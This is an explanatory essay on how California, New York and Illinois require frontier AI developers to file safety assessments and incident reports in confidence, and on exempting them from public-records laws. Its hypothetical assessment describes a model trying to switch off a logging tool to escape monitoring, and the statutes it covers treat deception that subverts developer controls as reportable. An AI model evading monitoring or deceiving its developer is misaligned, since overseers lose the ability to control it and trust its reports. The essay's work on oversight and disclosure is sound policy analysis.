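# Confidential AI safety filings to regulators and their exemption from public-records laws

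## How confidential safety filings work and what objections they must meet

Confidential AI safety filings are documents that AI companies must by law send to a government agency, and that the agency may or must keep from the public. They include assessments of how dangerous a model could be and reports of things that have gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require filings from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold set by law.

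Each American state has a public-records law that normally lets anyone ask to see what a state agency holds. The federal counterpart is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A confidential filing therefore needs both a legal duty on the company to file and an exemption from the public-records law.

### From the developer to the records request

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

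Suppose such a company's engineers let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's own machines. The safety staff assess whether this internal use creates a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

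The company must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its internal-use risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It uploads the summary through a secure portal. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and also directs developers and members of the public to use it to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A large developer that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Cal OES must limit access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know its contents.

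A journalist now asks Cal OES for every internal-use risk summary it has received. The request falls under the California Legislature's *California Public Records Act* (2021), which reorganised an older statute and presumes that records are open. The Act covers any writing about the public's business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". Cal OES retains the summary, so it is a public record even though the company wrote it. The requester's purpose makes no difference under the Act, so a rival AI company would have the same right to an answer. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* (2023), a handbook for requesters, the agency has 10 calendar days to respond and can take another 14 in unusual circumstances.

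Cal OES can withhold a record only if it cites an express exemption or shows that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. If only some passages qualify, the agency must redact them and release the rest. According to the First Amendment Coalition, other California statutes contain several hundred express exemptions, including one for strawberry marketing information.

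SB 53 added another exemption, which covers internal-use risk summaries, critical safety incident reports and reports from certain whistleblowing employees. To refuse the journalist's request, Cal OES has to show only that the document belongs to the exempt class. Lawyers call this a categorical exemption because nobody weighs the public interest in each record or looks for passages to release. Without it, Cal OES would have to defend its refusal for each summary, perhaps before a judge, and a developer deciding how frankly to write could not know in advance which sentences would stay secret.

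The state constitution makes such exemptions a little harder to write. Courts must read any limit on public access narrowly, and a legislature that creates a new limit must state what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protecting. In SB 53, the Legislature stated that publishing the reports' contents might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That finding does not cover trade secrets, although other parts of the statute protect them. This could matter if someone challenges the exemption over a summary that is commercially sensitive but not dangerous.

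### Exemption, privilege and duty of secrecy

An exemption from the public-records law covers only requests made under that law. Suppose a person injured by an AI system sues the developer, and the plaintiff's lawyer demands the summary from Cal OES as evidence. The California Public Records Act doesn't change litigants' rights under the discovery rules, which govern how each side obtains evidence before trial, so Cal OES couldn't use the exemption to refuse. To refuse, the agency would need a privilege, a rule of evidence that lets its holder decline to produce a document in court. SB 53 creates no privilege for the filings, so the agency would have to find one elsewhere in California law.

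An exemption usually allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid the agency to release it. The California Legislature wrote this rule into the California Public Records Act for the Act's main list of exemptions, with an exception where another law prohibits disclosure. SB 53's exemption contains no prohibition either, so it would not stop a Cal OES official from releasing the summary because she thinks people ought to know about the risk. A legislature that wants to prevent such a release has to impose a duty of secrecy on the official.

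SB 53's closest provision to such a duty is its instruction to limit access to staff with a need to know. That instruction covers reports about internal use but not critical safety incident reports, and the statute's penalties apply to developers, not to officials. A release would also be hard to undo, because an agency that discloses an exempt record to one member of the public generally gives up the exemption for everyone. The agency can still share the record with another agency that agrees to keep it confidential.

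### The trade-secret and compelled-speech objections

Companies argue that disclosure laws unconstitutionally destroy their trade secrets and force them to speak. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made both arguments in December 2025, when it sued to block a different California law, AB 2013. That law makes developers publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models.

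A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI described its training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is that the state destroys a secret's value by making a company publish it, and that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the claim depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information.

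AB 2013 requires publication, which makes it easier to challenge than a law that requires filing the document with an agency. Sokhansanj calls filing with regulators, together with the right to redact published documents, a "safety valve" that can reduce a state's exposure to trade-secret claims. Some exposure remains because an agency can leak a document, share it or later decide to release it.

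The compelled-speech objection starts from the rule that the First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. For example, a public school cannot force a pupil to recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The rule can also apply to statements of fact, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes. The level of review that a court applies determines how much a government must prove to defend a disclosure law, and often decides the case.

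Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. They presume the law is unconstitutional, and the government must show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws pass this test.

Under intermediate scrutiny, courts consider whether a law directly advances a substantial interest. They generally apply this test to commercial speech, which proposes a transaction or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. The district court in xAI's case used this test and declined to block AB 2013, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI appealed and argued before the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026. The court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal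 their training data?* (2026).

The most lenient review comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a Supreme Court case of 1985. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that clients might still owe some costs. The Court upheld the rule because it called only for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of the lawyers' own services, and it held that such rules should stand unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. (Courts also have a test called exacting scrutiny, which they use mainly for campaign-finance and donor disclosures.)

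The Supreme Court limited that leniency in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including centers that oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the requirement did not cover most of the clinics that served the same women and California could have run its own advertising campaign.

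The Court also ruled against a second notice, for unlicensed centers. It assumed that *Zauderer* might apply, but said the state must still prove that a disclosure remedies a harm that is more than hypothetical and reaches no further than reasonably necessary, which the state had not done. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

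AI safety filings do not fit these categories well. Unlike the law in *NIFLA*, SB 53 does not give companies a script, and the date of an incident is a plain fact. But a company's estimate of how likely its model is to evade control is a judgment that experts may dispute, and it does not appear in an advertisement. Courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies beyond deceptive advertising, though most that have considered the question think it does. States can also argue that some courts have been more lenient about filings that go only to the government than about publication.

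### Why legislators use confidential filing

The fullest case for these filings comes from a working group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but the Legislature cited the group's work in SB 53's opening findings. The report starts from the premise that developers know far more about their models than the state does. It compares them to the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. AI developers also told the public little about how they reduce risks, and 14 major developers averaged 31% for transparency on this in a 2024 index.

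Incident reporting is one way to narrow the gap. A regulator that collects reports can learn of harms that nobody thought to list in advance and notice when several companies' systems share a flaw. Companies only have to do the work of reporting when something happens. Bommasani and colleagues propose defining reportable events narrowly at first, and making reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They would also let agencies share anonymised findings with other companies that could use them.

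Compliance with safety reporting rules can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Agencies also need staff to read the reports. The federal cybersecurity agency's estimated cost of handling mandatory incident reports over ten years runs into the billions of dollars. Confidentiality is partly an answer to underreporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, keeps reports of safety incidents confidential to encourage people to submit them.

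Some details are also dangerous to publish. A company can usually describe a general type of risk without helping an attacker, especially if other models have already shown it. But describing a specific, unrepaired vulnerability could help one, so the people who can fix it should hear about it first. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give commercial secrets to the government at little risk, provided the government keeps its systems secure.

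The same report still recommends that policy should often put public disclosure first, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot harm from a technology and government resources are limited. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more forcefully for disclosure in its brief defending AB 2013. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its legal fellows objects that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". Confidential filing only partly meets that objection. The company can no longer keep its assessment entirely to itself, but it still writes the summary, and no outsider can compare the summary with what the company tells the public.

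Secrecy can protect the agency too. California's highest court has called access to government records "a fundamental interest of citizenship", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to the state's law. One purpose of that access is to let people see whether officials are doing their jobs. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, but not their internal-use risk summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor from 2027 also covers only incidents. A journalist would therefore have trouble finding out if Cal OES did not read the summaries.

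Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related complaint, "transparency washing", in which disclosure becomes a substitute for acting on the problem. Their remedy includes a concrete plan for how people will analyse the information and act on it. Newspapers and universities can do some of that work unasked when documents are published, but if filings are confidential, only the agency and those it chooses to tell can do it.

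## Choosing what to publish and what to file in confidence

Anyone drafting an AI safety law has to decide, for each kind of information, whether the company should publish it, file it with the state in confidence, or keep it to itself. California, New York and Illinois made almost the same decisions, largely because California legislated first and the other two states borrowed its wording.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. She objected at the time that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the text with one much closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with Senate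 Bill 315 (SB 315), which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate them across the country. If a fourth state required companies to publish their internal-use risk summaries, the other three could no longer keep the same information secret.

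### What companies must publish

In California, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Public.Law's codified text, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds). The company must also explain how it handles the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

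A framework is a set of promises, which is the best reason to publish it. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty, and people who have read the framework can report a breach to the Attorney General. Publication also adds little burden for most companies. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

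The weakness is that each company decides what to promise. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a vague approach is easy to comply with. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical. They do cover the same ten subjects, but New York's wording gives an enforcer a better argument against a vague description.

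Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that developers often publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check companies' claims more easily.

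The duty to publish a transparency report begins at deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses a model only for its own work has not deployed it, so it could run the model for a year on its most sensitive systems without publishing a report. Unless a critical safety incident occurred, the internal-use risk summary would be the only account of the model's risks that SB 53 required the company to give outsiders.

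Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company might black out the design of the system that protects its model weights and note that it has removed two paragraphs of security detail.

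SB 53 does not provide for anyone outside the company to check its redactions. The company does not have to send Cal OES the original, and the agency has no right under the statute to inspect it. The Attorney General would probably have to open an investigation or sue to see it. The statute also does not say when the five-year retention period starts. If it starts at publication, a company could lawfully destroy the original while the model is still in use. New York's first version of the RAISE Act avoided this problem by requiring companies to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, according to the news site PYMNTS. The amendment replaced that rule with California's.

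### What companies file in confidence

SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not directly order the developer to carry out an assessment. That obligation comes from the framework, in which the developer must explain how it assesses internal risks and which it must then follow. SB 53 also does not specify what the summary must contain, so two developers could file summaries that Cal OES cannot compare.

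A California company can also change the three-month schedule without Cal OES's consent, whereas in New York the receiving office must agree. Illinois follows New York but is less clear, because its phrase "agreed upon by the Agency" could refer to the schedule or only to the updates the company sends about it.

SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish, but not their filings. This makes little difference in practice, because a company writing a summary can leave things out. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to public statements, so on its wording it also covers the confidential summaries.

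Companies must also file reports of critical safety incidents. All three states use the same definition, under which any of these events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the company, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
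- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All three states set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They all exclude several risks, including those from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

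The definition leaves unclear whether a company must report a smaller harm that comes from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model starts a cyberattack that could have caused $2 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $30 million. The company could say that no catastrophe occurred. A regulator could reply that the definition requires only that the risk materialised and did harm. A drafter can prevent this dispute by stating whether the actual harm must reach the threshold.

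Only the provision on deception covers events in which nobody has yet suffered harm. If a thief copies the weights of a company's most capable model, the company has no incident to report until the theft hurts someone. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that also includes tampering with weights or stealing them if this leads to property damage, but that definition only helps to determine which employees the chapter covers. Under the provision on deception, the developer has to judge whether the model's behaviour shows a materially increased risk, and people outside the company rarely have the evidence to dispute that judgement.

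A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than Cal OES. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule.

Counsel Stack's copy of the code gives the four items that Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include:

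- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could cover all four required items in two sentences: "On March 3, a model that we use internally switched off a monitoring tool and hid this from our staff. We concluded that this behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk." Cal OES could not tell from this report which model was involved, whether customers were using it too, how long the tool was off, what the model did in that time or whether the company had fixed the problem. The company may file an amended report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

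A short report makes sense in the first days after an incident, when the company may not know the cause. The usual remedy would be a fuller report once the company has investigated, but none of the three statutes requires one. New York's office can require one by rule, because its powers expressly extend to information about what happened afterward.

Cal OES also accepts confidential reports from the public, but the four items are poorly suited to those reports. Someone whose hospital suffered a cyberattack can give the date and describe the damage, but is unlikely to know whether the attack came from a model that a company was using internally. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

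SB 53 gives employees a separate way to report concerns. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer outside the safety team is not a covered employee and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

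Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The table of contents in New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on employee reports. New York's Attorney General instead invites AI workers to use her office's existing whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

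### How the three laws differ

The table below compares the three statutes. The New York column follows the amended text on the New York State Senate's website. The Illinois column follows the enrolled bill (the version both chambers passed) in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
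| Recipient agency | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trigger | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
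| Who sees internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff, and other government bodies that the office chooses | Staff of the agency and the Attorney General with a specific need to know |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
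| First annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

When the deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. A California developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its staff finished investigating, which could take weeks, and that the 15 days started only then. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to hold a reasonable belief, so a company gains nothing by delaying its conclusion. But agencies will also receive more reports from companies that do not yet understand what happened, and some of those reports will be wrong.

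Who receives a report affects what companies are willing to write in it. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties. The enforcer gets early evidence, but a company's lawyers have a reason to cut every sentence that might look like an admission. California sends the reports to its emergency agency, Cal OES, which may pass them on. New York chose a financial regulator, whose new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

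New York and Illinois also make large developers pay the cost of administering the law, which helps with the shortage of staff to read the filings. Each large developer must submit a disclosure statement with its main owners and contact details. New York's registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details, whereas SB 53 has no such register. The lists will let readers see which companies have accepted that the law covers them and which are missing.

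All three laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must report such an incident, yet these laws set no fine if it doesn't. Drafters who want these reports should extend the penalties to every developer that has to file, perhaps with a lower maximum for smaller companies.

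The states also let companies satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the agency designates one. In California, that standard need not require any report to the state, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from companies that choose it. New York avoids this by requiring those companies to send its office a copy whenever they report to federal authorities. Illinois doesn't require copies, but it accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits.

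### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use risk summaries. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result.

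The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, and the audit's methods.

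Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask to see the report, the company only has to show them the redacted version. It keeps the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

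Under this arrangement, an auditor can compare an internal-use risk summary with the assessment behind it, and both with what the company has told the public. The other two states have no such auditor. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot tie payment to the outcome. The company also decides first what to redact from a report on its own conduct. A state that trusts its agency to keep secrets could require the company to file the full report in confidence. Illinois seems to have anticipated that officials might sometimes hold a full report, because its public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports in their possession.

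The auditor also does not have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident it should have, because the duty to report such incidents is in a different section of the law.

### Matching the information to the channel

Some information, most clearly a company's framework, should be public because its value depends on people outside the government reading it. If a company filed its framework in confidence, an employee at another firm could not notice that its thresholds were unusually lax, and a customer could not compare it with a competitor's. The names of registered developers and their owners should be public for similar reasons, and publishing them gives an attacker nothing useful. Details of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, so the framework can state the general approach while the company files the details in confidence or keeps them internal.

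The results of risk assessments for a model that a company is releasing belong in both a public summary and a confidential filing. The people who will use the model, or suffer if someone misuses it, have a strong claim to know what the company found. But some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as the particular steps in making a pathogen with which the model gave unusually good help. The public summary can state that the model gave useful help with biological weapons in testing and that the company has added safeguards. An agency needs more detail to judge whether those safeguards are adequate, but under all three laws it receives only the published version. A drafter could require companies to file a fuller version in confidence.

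It is harder to decide whether to publish assessments of internal use. A company has good reasons to keep them from rivals, because they may reveal that an unreleased model exists and what it can do. They may also describe weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. But internal use has no customers who might notice a problem and complain, and the danger extends beyond the company's offices. As a compromise, a company could publish the date and overall conclusion of each assessment and put the reasoning in the confidential summary. None of the three states requires this. A bare conclusion such as "risk remains low" would give readers almost no information and might reassure them without good reason, but it would commit the company to a public position that officials could check against its filings.

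The case for keeping an incident report secret is strongest at first, before the company has repaired the flaw. After the repair, the danger that publication will help an attacker mostly disappears, while other developers could still learn from the mistake. People harmed by the incident may also need the information to seek compensation. A law could therefore require a confidential report first and a public account later, with an exception for details that remain dangerous. The three states instead publish only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports.

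Reports from employees have the strongest case for confidentiality. Only a handful of people on a safety team may know about a particular test, so managers could identify an unnamed author from the report's contents. The number of reports and their general subjects are safer to publish, provided there are enough reports to hide any one person. Reports from the public need less protection, since their authors can publish them themselves. But they may contain a victim's medical details or an unchecked accusation, so an agency should not publish them automatically.

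### One assessment divided three ways

A hypothetical assessment shows how a company could divide its findings between what it publishes and what it files in confidence. Suppose a large California developer is using an unreleased model to write code internally. Its safety staff give the model 400 tasks to test whether it would try to escape monitoring. In 12 of them, it tries to switch off a logging tool. The monitoring system catches 11 attempts but misses one because an internal account had unnecessary permissions. The staff judge that the company can keep using the model if they block its access to training systems until engineers correct the permissions.

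The model's behaviour occurred during a test designed to elicit it, so it is not a critical safety incident and the company does not have to file an incident report. Cal OES will learn of the result only from the next internal-use risk summary. The public may learn of it later, from the transparency report that accompanies the model's release.

| Finding | Public summary | Confidential summary | Material the company keeps |
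|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model sometimes tried to avoid monitoring, and the company's controls caught most attempts | 12 attempts in 400 tasks, of which monitoring caught 11 | The test tasks and full records of each run |
| Weakness | The company found and corrected a weakness in its internal controls | An internal account had excessive permissions | The account's name, its exact permissions and the relevant code |
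| Response | The company restricted the model's access until it had corrected the weakness | Which kinds of system the model could not reach, and the date for the repair | Security settings and engineers' instructions |
| Judgment | The company considered the remaining risk acceptable | The reasons, any serious disagreement among staff, and what would change the decision | Drafts and internal messages |

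The confidential summary omits the account's name because an official can assess the risk without it, and a leak would do less damage. The company keeps the test tasks to itself because, if they became public, a later model might be trained on them and learn to behave well only on those tasks.

SB 53 would not guarantee a filing as useful as this one. It does not require numbers, reasons or an account of disagreement among staff, and it gives Cal OES no right to request the material that the company keeps. The company may not even have to keep that material, because the five-year rule covers information that a company redacts from a published document but not information that it omits from a summary. A company can therefore avoid the rule by writing less. A drafter can close this gap by requiring companies to preserve the assessment behind each summary, list the supporting records in the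 filing, and produce them if the agency asks.

The division also lets officials check the public version against the confidential summary. An official who reads that controls caught "most attempts" can see in the summary that this means 11 out of 12. If the company had publicly claimed that its controls caught every attempt, the summary would contradict the claim, and the state would have evidence of a false statement about catastrophic risk.

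## Writing the public-records exemption

After a legislature decides what companies should file in confidence, it has to exempt those filings from the state's public-records law. California did this in one sentence and New York in two. Illinois listed five kinds of record in its AI law and added a line to its Freedom of Information Act that refers to the list. Small differences in wording between these similar exemptions can determine whether an agency may withhold a staff email, a copy in another office, or a report of an event that turned out to be minor.

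### The three clauses compared

The table below draws on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* (the March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act), and Illinois's SB 315.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Exempt if submitted to Cal OES under the reporting section | Exempt if submitted to the office under the reporting section | "Any report" submitted to the agency or the Attorney General is exempt |
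| Internal-use risk summaries | A "report of assessments" under section 22757.12 is exempt | A "report of assessments" under section 1421 is exempt | "Any report of an assessment" under section 10(e) is exempt |
| Employee reports | Exempt | No provision | Exempt if made under section 30 |
| Audit material | No provision | No provision | Unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers are exempt |
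| Copies sent to other public bodies | No provision | "Any report transmitted" is exempt | No provision |

All three laws require companies to file a "summary" of their internal-use assessments but exempt a "report" of them from public-records laws. In California the mismatch probably does no harm, because the exemption refers to section 22757.12, and the summary is the only document that section requires a company to send to Cal OES.

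New York copied California's sentence but put the duty to file summaries in section 1422. Its exemption still refers to section 1421, which covers documents that companies publish. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, repeats the reference in its account of the enacted law. Read literally, the exemption protects documents that are already public but not the summaries. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, especially since the law also requires the office to accept the summaries confidentially. But a requester could reasonably raise the point, and the legislature could settle it by correcting the section number.

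Illinois made a similar mistake with employee reports. Its exemption cites section 30 of the law, which concerns the relationship with other laws, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A safety engineer who reports her employer must therefore rely on a court to overlook the wrong number, or on a general exemption for personal information to hide her name. Drafters can guard against both errors by describing each document in words as well as citing a section.

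None of the three clauses covers the urgent 24-hour warning if a company gives it to the police rather than the recipient agency. California's police can rely on a separate exemption for investigation records. But they must usually release specified information about the crimes they investigate, according to the California Legislature's *AB 748* (2018).

Companies may also report events that turn out not to be critical safety incidents, especially under the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. All three exemptions cover a report "of a critical safety incident", so a requester could argue that a false alarm is an ordinary public record. SB 53 also encourages companies to report incidents involving less powerful models, but its exemption may not cover those reports because its definition of a critical safety incident requires a frontier model. If such reports lost their protection, disclosure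 would mainly affect the most cautious companies.

### Categorical or case by case

Without a categorical exemption, each state would apply its ordinary exemptions to a filing, passage by passage.

A California agency would have two main arguments for withholding a passage. The first is that the passage contains a trade secret. Section 1060 of the state's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it and stop others from disclosing it, unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. The second is the public-interest test, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Character of exemptions* calls the "catchall" exemption. The constitutional right of access makes this test harder to pass, and the Reporters Committee notes that an agency can no longer get far by claiming that access would serve no public purpose.

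New York also presumes that records are open. According to *New York Public Record Laws*, a guide from PEER, an environmental group for public employees, an agency can withhold trade secrets, and other information from a business if release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the business. A company can ask for this protection when it files. New York has no catch-all exemption, but an agency may withhold a record if release could endanger someone's life or safety.

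Illinois exempts trade secrets and commercial information that a business supplies under a claim of confidentiality, if release would cause competitive harm. The agency must prove that an exemption applies by clear and convincing evidence.

In the hypothetical summary in the previous section, a monitoring system missed one of a model's 12 attempts to switch off a logging tool. Under these tests, the failure would probably not count as a trade secret in any of the three states, because although it is embarrassing, a rival could hardly use it to build a better product. The argument that disclosure would be dangerous is stronger while the faulty account permissions remain in place, and weak after engineers have corrected them. A reporter would probably get the passage about the failure after a delay of a few months, while a passage on the design of the monitoring system might stay secret for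 years.

Many people would consider that result sensible, and it is the best argument against a categorical exemption. But to reach it, an emergency agency would have to judge claims about AI engineering within the deadlines for answering requests, and companies would have reason to mark every page as a trade secret. These burdens are easiest to justify for old summaries and hardest to justify for a report that arrives during an incident.

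Some state exemptions cover only part of a document. Illinois's Freedom of Information Act exempts only the "security portions" of certain transit safety plans and investigation reports, so the rest of each document has no special protection. An AI law could likewise exempt only the passages on security and monitoring.

New York's law on business assistance (Justia, *Exemption from disclosure requirements*) makes applicants' proprietary information confidential "to the fullest extent permitted" by the ordinary exemptions. The agency must still satisfy the tests for those exemptions, so the phrase can mislead a drafter by sounding stronger than it is.

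A legislature can also let officials read a document without keeping a copy. In New York, the state's homeland security commissioner can see security audits of power plants and transmission lines, but the owners retain "exclusive custody and control" of them, according to Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022). This leaves an agency with less to leak or release, but officials who want to consult the document again after an accident must ask the company for it. The approach is also riskier in California, where a public record includes a writing that an agency has "used", even if the agency did not keep a copy.

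### Waymo's suit against the DMV

A dispute over self-driving cars in California shows how the ordinary exemptions can work for safety records. In early 2021 the developer Waymo applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its vehicles on public streets. It had to explain how the cars handled basic driving tasks and worked with the company's support staff. Waymo marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential.

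In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the records. Waymo supplied redacted copies, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. In January 2022 Waymo agreed to release part of what it had redacted. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court ordered it not to, so Waymo sued.

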